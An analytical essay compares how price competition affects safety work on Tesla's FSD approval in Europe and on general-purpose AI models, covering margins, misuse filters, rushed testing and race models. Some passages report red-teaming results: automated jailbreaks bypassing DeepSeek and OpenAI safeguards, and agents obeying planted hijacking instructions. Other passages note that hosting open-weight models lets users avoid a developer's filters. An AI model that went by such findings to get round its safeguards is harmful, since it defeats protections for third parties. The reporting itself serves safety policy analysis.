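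The Chinese draft took most of its warnings for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road from this regulation, which requires them because drivers supervise a system less as it gets better. According to the regulation, such monitoring can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It also lets drivers look away for five seconds before the first warning, which is a long time. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

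After approval, the most serious events to monitor are collisions that set off an airbag or injure someone badly enough to need medical help. Such a collision counts if the system was on or in standby, so it still counts if the driver brakes at the last moment and the system drops into standby. It doesn't count if the driver had switched the system off completely, whereas the American reporting order covers crashes where the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds.

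The first version of the UN regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. By 2026 carmakers could also get approval for hands-free driving on motorways. In April 2026 an expert group proposed allowing hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The proposal also includes rules for managing safety after sale and for testing algorithms that don't follow written rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Tesla's FSD went beyond even these planned changes, according to ETSC, so Tesla needed an exception.

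### How one country can approve what the rules don't allow

Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) allows exceptions to type-approval rules for new technology. A carmaker must apply to one national authority, explain why its technology is incompatible with the rules, and prove with test results that it is at least as safe as technology that complies. The authority can then grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country, though other member states may choose to accept it.

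If a rule requires hands on the wheel, Tesla therefore has to show that driving without them is no more dangerous, not that FSD saves lives or drives better than people. This standard is lower than the one in Tesla's marketing, but it is still hard to meet, because detecting a small increase in serious crashes would take hundreds of millions of kilometers of driving.

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so with a few smaller allies they can block a proposal. If the Commission formally refuses, the provisional approvals end six months later, but countries that accepted them may still register cars built before then. If the Commission agrees, the approval lasts at least 36 months, and it may limit the number of vehicles.

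Under Article 40, the Commission must then adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer can use the technology. The vote on Tesla's system will therefore affect what makers of cheap cars can sell in Europe towards the end of the decade. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) urges the Commission to make these policy decisions openly.

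### The Dutch approval of 10 April 2026

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's FSD for more than 18 months. Testing comprised 3,000 hours and over 1,000 runs on test tracks and public roads, including runs on busy city streets and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving and checked how Tesla had collected and analyzed its figures.

Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's online summary of its safety case, lists the five exemptions it requested:

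- hands-free driving on motorways, with maneuvers that the car starts itself
- the same on other roads
- permission to start a maneuver even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention
- sharper cornering than the rules allow
- driving faster than the detected speed limit, in certain cases, to match other traffic.

To support the third request, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning. That is almost 13 million lane changes by drivers who had just been distracted.

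Most of Tesla's crash evidence also comes from North America. Depending on the type of road, cars with FSD on had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, so they drove 1.7 to 3.2 times farther between collisions. That is well short of the "seven times" in the slides for Swedish regulators. Comparing Teslas with Teslas, and separating types of road, apparently removes much of the advantage. The summary includes the caveats that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or difficult situations, and that drivers choose when to use FSD.

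RDW says that the European and American versions of FSD are not directly comparable. This is a reasonable answer to critics who cite American crashes, but it also weakens Tesla's case. If the versions differ that much, the billions of kilometers driven in America are also weak evidence that FSD is safe in Europe.

Tesla's European evidence is more limited. Its engineers drove about 1.28 million kilometers in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. The company also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of its roundabout tests, so it failed about one in 90. At that rate, a driver who goes through two roundabouts a day would see a failure every six or seven weeks. Most of these failures may be harmless, but they are rare enough that the driver could stop expecting them.

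#### What 24 million kilometers can show

By June, Dutch owners had driven 24 million kilometers "without any relevant incidents." By the rule of three, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one incident per 8 million kilometers. Belgium accepted the Dutch approval the same month, relying on the Dutch tests and 5,000 kilometers with one car, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026).

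| Evidence | Distance | Highest rate compatible with no incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian test car | 5,000 km | one per 1,700 km |
| Tesla's engineers in Europe | 1.28 million km | one per 430,000 km |
| Dutch owners until June | 24 million km | one per 8 million km |
| Needed to match the American death rate | 400 million km | one per 134 million km |

The Dutch figure is the strongest of the first three because the drivers were ordinary owners. At the same pace, they would need about three years to cover 400 million kilometers.

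For less serious crashes, the record is hard to interpret without RDW's definition of a relevant incident. American police record roughly one crash per 850,000 kilometers of driving, or about 28 in 24 million kilometers. The Dutch Teslas' record shows no relevant incidents over that distance, but RDW's definition probably leaves some crashes out, because other drivers run into the back of even a perfectly driven car. Publishing the definition and the number of excluded crashes would make the figure much more useful.

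For now, RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Dutch owners were driving about 11 million kilometers a month with FSD, so if a defect caused one serious crash per 2 million kilometers, the first monthly report would include five or six such crashes. With yearly reports, about 65 could happen before RDW saw the pattern.

### What other countries objected to

#### Speeding

Until autumn 2026, drivers could let FSD exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, such as to 75 km/h where the limit was 50. Traficom said this was meant for cases where the car misreads the limit, and that Tesla also argued that a car obeying the limit could disrupt faster traffic. But the agency noted that the setting also let drivers speed deliberately.

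The table shows what happens if a pedestrian steps out 26 meters ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after one second.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 26 m | stops just in time |
| 55 km/h (10% over) | 30 m | 28 km/h |
| 75 km/h (50% over) | 48 m | 67 km/h |

ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked member states to reject both the speed offset setting and the function that adapts the car's speed to traffic. A spokesperson quoted by GoAuto (2026) understood that Sweden would vote for approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, although the Swedish agency said it was still assessing its position.

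Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). InsideEVs reports that Tesla similarly replied that the driver can take over at any time. Holding the driver responsible settles who should pay the fine, but it doesn't make pedestrians safer. A carmaker that offers a setting for exceeding the speed limit also makes speeding easier.

#### Attention and control

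Besides distraction, Finland's agency, Traficom, was concerned that a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to put them back before steering, while watching traffic and possibly while the wheel is turning. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip. Traficom also questioned overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills because, according to Tesla's manual, the system works less well on very curved roads. The agency's overall view was still positive, and it noted that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

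In April, ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed drivers' overreliance on FSD after days, weeks and months of use. RDW answered publicly that FSD monitors drivers strictly. That answer would be more convincing with figures for how often drivers stop watching the road, and how quickly they take over, after several months of use.

#### Undisclosed data and regulatory independence

Tesla asked to keep the Dutch safety file sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). In October, a Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal reprinted as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), gave outsiders a better view. Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails and had seven traffic safety researchers examine Tesla's studies.

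A Tesla study compared the company's professional drivers using FSD in Europe with ordinary owners driving manually. The distance driven with FSD was too short to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking, honking and failure to use turn signals. Seven researchers thought hard braking could be a useful substitute for crashes, but honking and turn signals were poor ones. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

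The emails show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. RDW staff often replied that they wanted to work with Tesla on "shared" objectives, which led five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles to question the authority's impartiality. RDW responded that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and that contact with them is a normal part of the process. Some contact is necessary, since engineers have to explain a system before anyone can test it. The emails give other countries a good reason to ask for the test results, though they don't prove that RDW approved an unsafe system.

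Responsibility for investigating crashes is also unclear. Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. ETSC (2026) reports that when a Swiss official asked who would analyze problems in the other countries that accept the approval, RDW said it would contact those countries' authorities and discuss the situation.

### From 50% to 10%

The objections led to a lower speed margin. After talks in September, Germany and Tesla agreed on 10% above the speed limit, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW had approved the change by 3 November. The margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier.

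These are improvements, because a pedestrian hit at 55 km/h is much more likely to survive than one hit at 75. But the margin applies to the limit the car detects, and a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. If the car reads 70 on a street with a limit of 50, it could go 77.

On 10 November the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), however, the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary to remove safety concerns. Jakobi doesn't specify those changes, so it is unclear whether the November list already covers them. By then, twelve member states had accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy.

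The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and that the next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December. On 4 December France, previously one of the strongest critics, announced that it would vote to approve Tesla's system. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback. With Germany and France in favor, approval looks likely, but it still needs support from enough other countries.

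Nearly all the known changes are to settings, warnings and the name. They cost Tesla far less than collecting better evidence would, and none of them makes the Dutch results public.

### Ratings that buyers can see

Type approval shows buyers only that a car met the minimum requirements. Euro NCAP awards cars up to five stars to show how far they exceed that minimum. In 2020 it introduced a separate grading for driver assistance, which scores how well the system drives, how well it keeps the driver engaged and how well the car copes in an emergency. The total is the emergency score plus the lower of the other two.

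In 2020, Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for emergencies. Euro NCAP counted only the lower of the first two scores, so the car's total was 36 + 95 = 131, which earned a "moderate" grade. A higher assistance score would not have raised the total, while better driver monitoring could have added up to 51 points. This scoring rule reverses the commercial incentive to monitor drivers leniently.

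The star rating changed in January 2026 and now has four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. The safe driving part gives driver monitoring more weight than before. It rewards systems that track the driver's eyes and head, and cars that act when the driver is unresponsive. A carmaker that saves money on the camera can therefore lose points in a published rating.

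Low-priced cars can do well in the star ratings. BYD's Dolphin Surf, the European version of the Seagull, earned five stars in 2025, while the Dacia Spring, a cheap electric car built in China for a European brand, got one star in 2021. These results come from the older tests and provide little information about assisted driving. BYD's Atto 3 also has five stars, but in 2024 Euro NCAP graded its driver assistance "not recommended".

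The ratings let buyers see part of a car's safety that would otherwise be hidden, which should help careful carmakers charge for it. Like other staged tests, they don't cover the rarest failures. For those, buyers still depend on the carmaker's own validation and on the authority that checks it.

### Does prior approval withstand price pressure?

BYD's Seagull went on sale in Europe in 2025 as the Dolphin Surf, at around €23,000 before discounts, far more than in China. It had adaptive cruise control and lane assistance, but not the God's Eye motorway navigation that BYD includes in China. European rules are probably only part of the reason for the omission, since BYD would also have to adapt the system to European roads and signs. The rules are a clearer obstacle to city navigation. Tesla needed an exemption to combine hands-free driving on ordinary roads with maneuvers that the car starts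 itself, so a Chinese system that did the same would need one too.

How well prior approval protects safety work depends on how well the authority enforces it. A carmaker can choose which country to approach first, and the commercial pressure may fall on that country's regulator. In November 2025, when Tesla publicly called for action on its application, RDW said it expected Tesla to show in February 2026 that FSD met the standards. RDW approved FSD in April, so the campaign doesn't seem to have made it abandon its checks to meet a date. However, Tesla had commercial reasons to hurry besides price competition, and there is not yet an equally well-documented case involving a cheap navigation system.

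An application, like validation, costs a small carmaker more per car, so waiting for the general rules to change may be cheaper.

If the technology saves lives, waiting for it means more deaths. Finland has about 6,500 Teslas that could use FSD, or 0.24% of its passenger cars, and roughly 200 road deaths a year. If those cars were involved in a proportionate share of the deaths, that would be about one every two years. Even if FSD prevented half of these, a six-month delay would mean about 0.12 additional deaths. The delay doesn't affect emergency braking, which EU law already requires in new cars.

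More lives are at stake with a cheap feature that reaches a tenth of all cars. On the same assumptions, a six-month delay would lead to about five more deaths in Finland. If the feature instead increased deaths by half, approving it six months early would also lead to about five more. The Commission's power to limit the number of vehicles is useful here because monthly reports from a smaller fleet could show which assumption is closer to the truth before most drivers have the feature.

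## General-purpose AI under price competition

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also in a price war. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Developers mostly charge by the token, which is about three quarters of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. Every answer uses computing power that the developer pays for, so a price cut can affect safety work that runs on each query as well as testing before release.

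### Which models are interchangeable

An open-weight model is the closest thing to a pure commodity. Its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computers can run it and sell access. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese developer, released GLM 5.3 Flash this way and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch suppliers. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* describes what followed, based on a study by the research group Epoch AI. A day later 12 competitors were selling the same model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use grew by 17%, so Zhipu's own traffic fell by about 70%.

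Different models are less interchangeable. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026). Buyers would be unlikely to pay 57 times as much if the two were equivalent. But many companies now use expensive models only for difficult work. DoorDash gives simpler coding tasks to Kimi, another Chinese model, and Mozilla's technology chief told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks.

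Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, goes further and treats models in general as a commodity, partly because a small open model matched one of Anthropic's on some benchmarks at a thirtieth of the input price. Spending doesn't yet support this, as Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' AI purchases, with a minor shift towards open models. As with driver assistance, the basic product is close to a commodity, but the most advanced one isn't.

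### Falling prices and falling costs

Chinese AI developers fought an early price war in May 2024. DeepSeek launched a model at 1 yuan per million input tokens, and within weeks Alibaba had cut one model's input price by 97% and Baidu had made two smaller models free. Price cuts have continued since then. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports reductions of up to 99% over six months, although at least one Chinese developer now charges as much as the leading American companies.

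The best-known estimate of the overall trend comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

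Other measures show much smaller price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford price index distinct from Zhou's article of the same title, uses posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price at constant quality by about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens before they answer. Zhu's quality adjustment is uncertain, since excluding benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes the result considerably.

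For safety, it matters whether a price falls because the developer's costs fell or because of competition. If a developer halves its costs and its price together, its margin as a share of the price stays the same. The price cuts listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) for the summer and autumn of 2026 include both kinds. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 is priced lower because it needs less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI, however, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% only five weeks after announcing the model, and without the cut a DeepSeek model would have offered better value on OpenAI's own chart. More efficient computing may explain part of that cut, but competition probably explains much of it. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September.

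Woolf sees no loss of answer quality in the cheaper models. That is reassuring for customers, but they can judge answer quality for themselves, so it is little evidence of how carefully the companies tested for rare dangers.

### What developers earn

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for AI developers are mostly computing. It doesn't subtract the cost of research or most training, so it can't be compared with the car industry's 3.2%, which is profit after all costs.

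| Developer | Gross margin | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 models sold by DeepSeek itself | 70–80% (estimate) | 2026 |
| Anthropic | about 65% (estimate) | 2026 |
| OpenAI | 33%, down from 40% | 2025 |
| Zhipu, access by the token | 24.6%, up from 18.9% in 2025 | first half of 2026 |
| MiniMax | 17.9%, down 11.8 points from late 2025 | first half of 2026 |

The DeepSeek and Zhipu figures come from 张 and the OpenAI figures from Dubach. The Anthropic estimate is by the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in 虎嗅网's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026), which also reports MiniMax's results. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies were still far less profitable than their American peers, but DeepSeek's estimated margin is an exception, so a low price doesn't always mean a thin margin.

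MiniMax is the clearest case of a margin squeeze, and 虎嗅网 names the price war as an important cause. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's gross margin was 69.4% on business services and 4.7% on consumer apps. Business customers brought in 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the consumer margin and the accounting categories stayed the same, the business margin must have dropped to about 26%.

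Anthropic has felt much less pressure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice.

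### Filters on every query

The premise about what buyers can't see is in some ways stronger for AI models than for cars. A badly tested car endangers its buyer, while a model that helps a criminal make a weapon mostly endangers strangers, so even a customer who could see all the safety work might not pay extra for the part that prevents such misuse. But businesses do care whether a model leaks their data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and large ones can test for this.

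Some safety costs are fixed, and others grow with use. A developer pays once to evaluate a model before release, however many people use it, but pays for filters and monitoring on every query.

Suppose a developer charges 1.00 for a batch of queries and spends 0.90 on computing. A filter that adds 5% to the computing costs 0.045, which is 45% of the margin of 0.10. If the computing costs only 0.50, the same filter costs 0.025, or 5% of the margin of 0.50. In general, a filter that adds a fraction *f* to computing takes this share of a gross margin *g*:

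f × (1 − g) / g

The table applies the formula to four developers, assuming that all direct costs are for computing and that the filter is an addition.

| Gross margin | Filter adds 23.7% | Filter adds 5% | Filter adds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (Anthropic) | 13% of the margin | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 33% (OpenAI) | 48% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 24.6% (Zhipu) | 73% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 17.9% (MiniMax) | 109% | 23% | 4.6% |

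*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built from smaller models to check conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. A company with MiniMax's margin would lose money on every query if its computing costs rose by 23.7%.

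A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that needs far less computing. A light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% to computing and the stronger filter adds 25%, but only 1 query in 100 reaches the stronger filter, the total increase is 0.75%. The actual system uses 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of filters needed, so if that generation added about 24%, the new one adds less than 1%. It refuses 0.05% of production queries.

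Developers therefore have little reason to drop such a filter just to save on computing. Free users are a partial exception because they bring in no subscription revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimates that OpenAI spends $2.9 billion on computing for 910 million free users. A filter would cost $145 million if it added 5% to that spending, but only $29 million if it added 1%.

Acting on what the filters find can be far more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. At third-quarter sales, that is roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion every three months. Many of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since reselling access can also break the terms. Still, a company keeps more revenue if it looks less hard for violations, and the temptation to do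 so grows when it is short of money.

A developer's filters are easier to avoid when its model is open-weight, because other companies can host it. Once Zhipu served only 22% of GLM 5.3 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter, filters on its own service could cover at most that share. The other 26 companies sold the same model, so a host that paid for a filter had to charge more or earn less than one that didn't. This fits the argument about thin margins better than anything in the car market, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many hosts run filters.

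### Testing before release

Testing before release is a much heavier financial burden for a small company than for a large one. A hypothetical $10 million evaluation program would have taken almost half of MiniMax's gross profit in the first half of 2026, but about a thousandth of Anthropic's.

For large developers, delaying a model's release is much more expensive than evaluating it. Lorica reports that models less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If delaying a new model by a month cost the company 5% of that month's sales, it would lose almost $300 million, or 30 times the cost of the evaluation program.

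Falling prices add to this pressure. Once a model first reaches a new level of performance, the lowest price for that level drops by 66% in a quarter, or about 30% a month. A developer that tests for an extra month may therefore enter a market where the same performance sells for about 30% less. Even a company with a high margin on each query can feel unable to delay a release for that extra month of testing.

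Price pressure and the race for capability tend to threaten different safety work. When margins are thin, companies are tempted to cut per-query costs, such as monitoring free users. Companies in a capability race are tempted to shorten anything that delays a release, even if they have plenty of money. Telling which pressure led to a cut requires knowing what the company cut and what its margins were at the time.

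#### Months, then days

The best-known account of shortened testing fits a race between developers better than it fits a price war. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. METR, a research group that evaluated o3 for OpenAI, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple agent setups.

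OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, since a thousand automated tests can run at once, but automation helps less with dangers that people discover only after weeks of experimenting with a model. The eight people were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published the hours it spent per model, so outsiders can't check either account. The newspaper's sources blamed competition to release new models, and OpenAI still had a gross margin of at least 33% that year.

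#### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies openly allow for competitive pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision, on the reasoning that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic's own model would add little to it.

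This reasoning is sound for a single release but less sound when several companies follow it. Suppose five companies relax their safeguards in turn, each because its own model would add only 5% to the risk that already exists. After all five have done so, the risk is 28% higher than it was at the start.

In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The company's stated reason was that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. Price appears in neither this explanation nor the two earlier clauses. A rival can trigger the clauses by releasing a dangerous model, but not by halving its prices.

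### Are cheap models less safe?

Independent tests have found large differences between models' safeguards. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, a networking company, randomly chose 50 harmful requests from a standard collection and used an automated method to try to get past each model's safeguards. The method worked for all 50 requests on DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, so R1's true failure rate for such requests was probably above 94%. It worked for 26% of requests on OpenAI's expensive o1-preview, but for 86% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost several times as much as R1.

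CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. The American government has an interest in this result because it competes with China over AI, but the result agrees with Cisco's. CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which suggests that price doesn't explain the safety gap.

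Thin margins probably don't explain it either, if DeepSeek's margins were anything like the 70–80% estimated for its later V4 models. The company may have given safeguards a lower priority. All the models in both tests are more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

Comparing models from one company removes many of these differences. Anthropic published a separate safety report for Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model of October 2025, and found that the model misbehaved less often in automated tests than the company's larger models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the result is evidence that a cheap model need not be less safe. Less capable models are also less useful to someone planning an attack, so they may need fewer safeguards.

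Cheap model variants don't always get much safety attention. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Its GPT-5 report that August covered the small versions, but mostly in an appendix. Testing the largest model can't fully replace testing the small ones, because developers often train small models separately and may weaken their refusals in the process. Small models also handle many queries, so even rare failures can happen often. A model that answers a billion queries a day and fails on one in 10 million would fail 100 times a day.

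### A race without prices

The standard model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), shows how safety can suffer even without price competition. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

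A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only with a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so that is about the most it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win is worthwhile when

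s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ/e*, capped at 1. A level above *Δ/e* would tempt the other team to overtake the leader.

| Lead of the best team | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Close races between hostile teams are the most dangerous. Extra teams can increase the danger because they tend to reduce the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly at random, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the whole range when there are two teams and a tenth when there are nine. The paper also finds that teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it has to give up to win.

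The model contains no customers, so it can't show whether a price war adds to the danger. It also assumes that one team wins permanently. But in Woolf's timeline, OpenAI and Anthropic traded releases and price cuts for three months, and neither shut the other out of the market. The prospect of a permanent win may still matter to the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself.

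### How companies might avoid the race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield replied to this kind of pessimism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, but argue that the outcome depends on incentives that people can change. Customers, courts and regulators can all make a rushed product less profitable. To illustrate how much these incentives matter, the table gives company A's profit for each combination of choices in an invented example. B's profits mirror A's.

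| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 10 | 4 |
| A rushes | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 6 each instead of the 10 they would earn if both tested. Suppose that customers now avoid a rushed model when a well-tested one is available, so that a company that rushes alone earns 9 instead of 12. A then does better by testing if it thinks the chance that B will test is more than two-thirds. If a company that tests alone also earns 5 instead of 4, a chance of more than one half is enough.

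The paper identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, gain little by rushing alone, lose little by being careful alone, gain a lot when everyone is careful, and suffer a lot when nobody is. Most of these appear in this example. Cheaper filters directly improve the third condition, because a company now loses very little by running them when its rivals don't. They help much less with a month of testing, because its main drawback is the delay.

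In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talk of a race is itself risky because it can convince companies and governments that they have no time for caution or cooperation. In the example, such talk makes A less confident that B will test. If that confidence falls below two thirds, A rushes, even though both would be better off testing.

#### Anthropic's delay

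On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic would take most such steps only together with the rest of the industry.

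The delay is good evidence that competition doesn't always force every developer to hurry. It is weaker evidence about price pressure, because Anthropic could afford to wait. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and one of the highest gross margins in the industry. A similar delay by a company with MiniMax's margins would be stronger evidence that developers can be cautious under price competition.

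Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's main benefit may therefore come from whatever security and alignment work the company completes before January.

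## Which remedies carry over to general-purpose AI

Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, and could afford to. Developers with thinner margins may need the kind of outside pressure that regulators, courts and independent testers put on carmakers. The table shows the problem each remedy for cars addresses and its closest equivalent for general-purpose AI models in December 2026.

| Remedy for cars | What it addresses | Closest AI equivalent | In force? |
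|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Companies cut work that buyers can't see | Risk reports in Europe and California, registration in China | Yes, but only China's resembles approval |
| Incident reports with deadlines | Regulators learn of failures too late | EU code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Control of updates | Companies cut unseen work after the sale | New public report for a substantially changed model | In California |
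| Limits on names and claims | Buyers can't see how safe a product is | Bans on misleading statements | Yes |
| Published independent tests | Buyers can't see how safe a product is | Voluntary tests and audits | Tests yes, California's audit scheme not yet |
| Liability or warranties | Companies don't pay for the harm they cause | Lawsuits, copyright guarantees | Partly |
| Price floors | Thin margins tempt companies to cut | General competition law | No specific rule |

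### Documents instead of approval

A carmaker that needs type approval can't easily skip the work an authority asks to see. China has the nearest equivalent for AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The checks focus on the content of a model's answers, including political content.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can release general-purpose models without asking for permission, but since August 2025 they have had to write technical documentation and explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, and developers that don't sign it must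 show that they comply in some other way. Under the code, a developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the day of release, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

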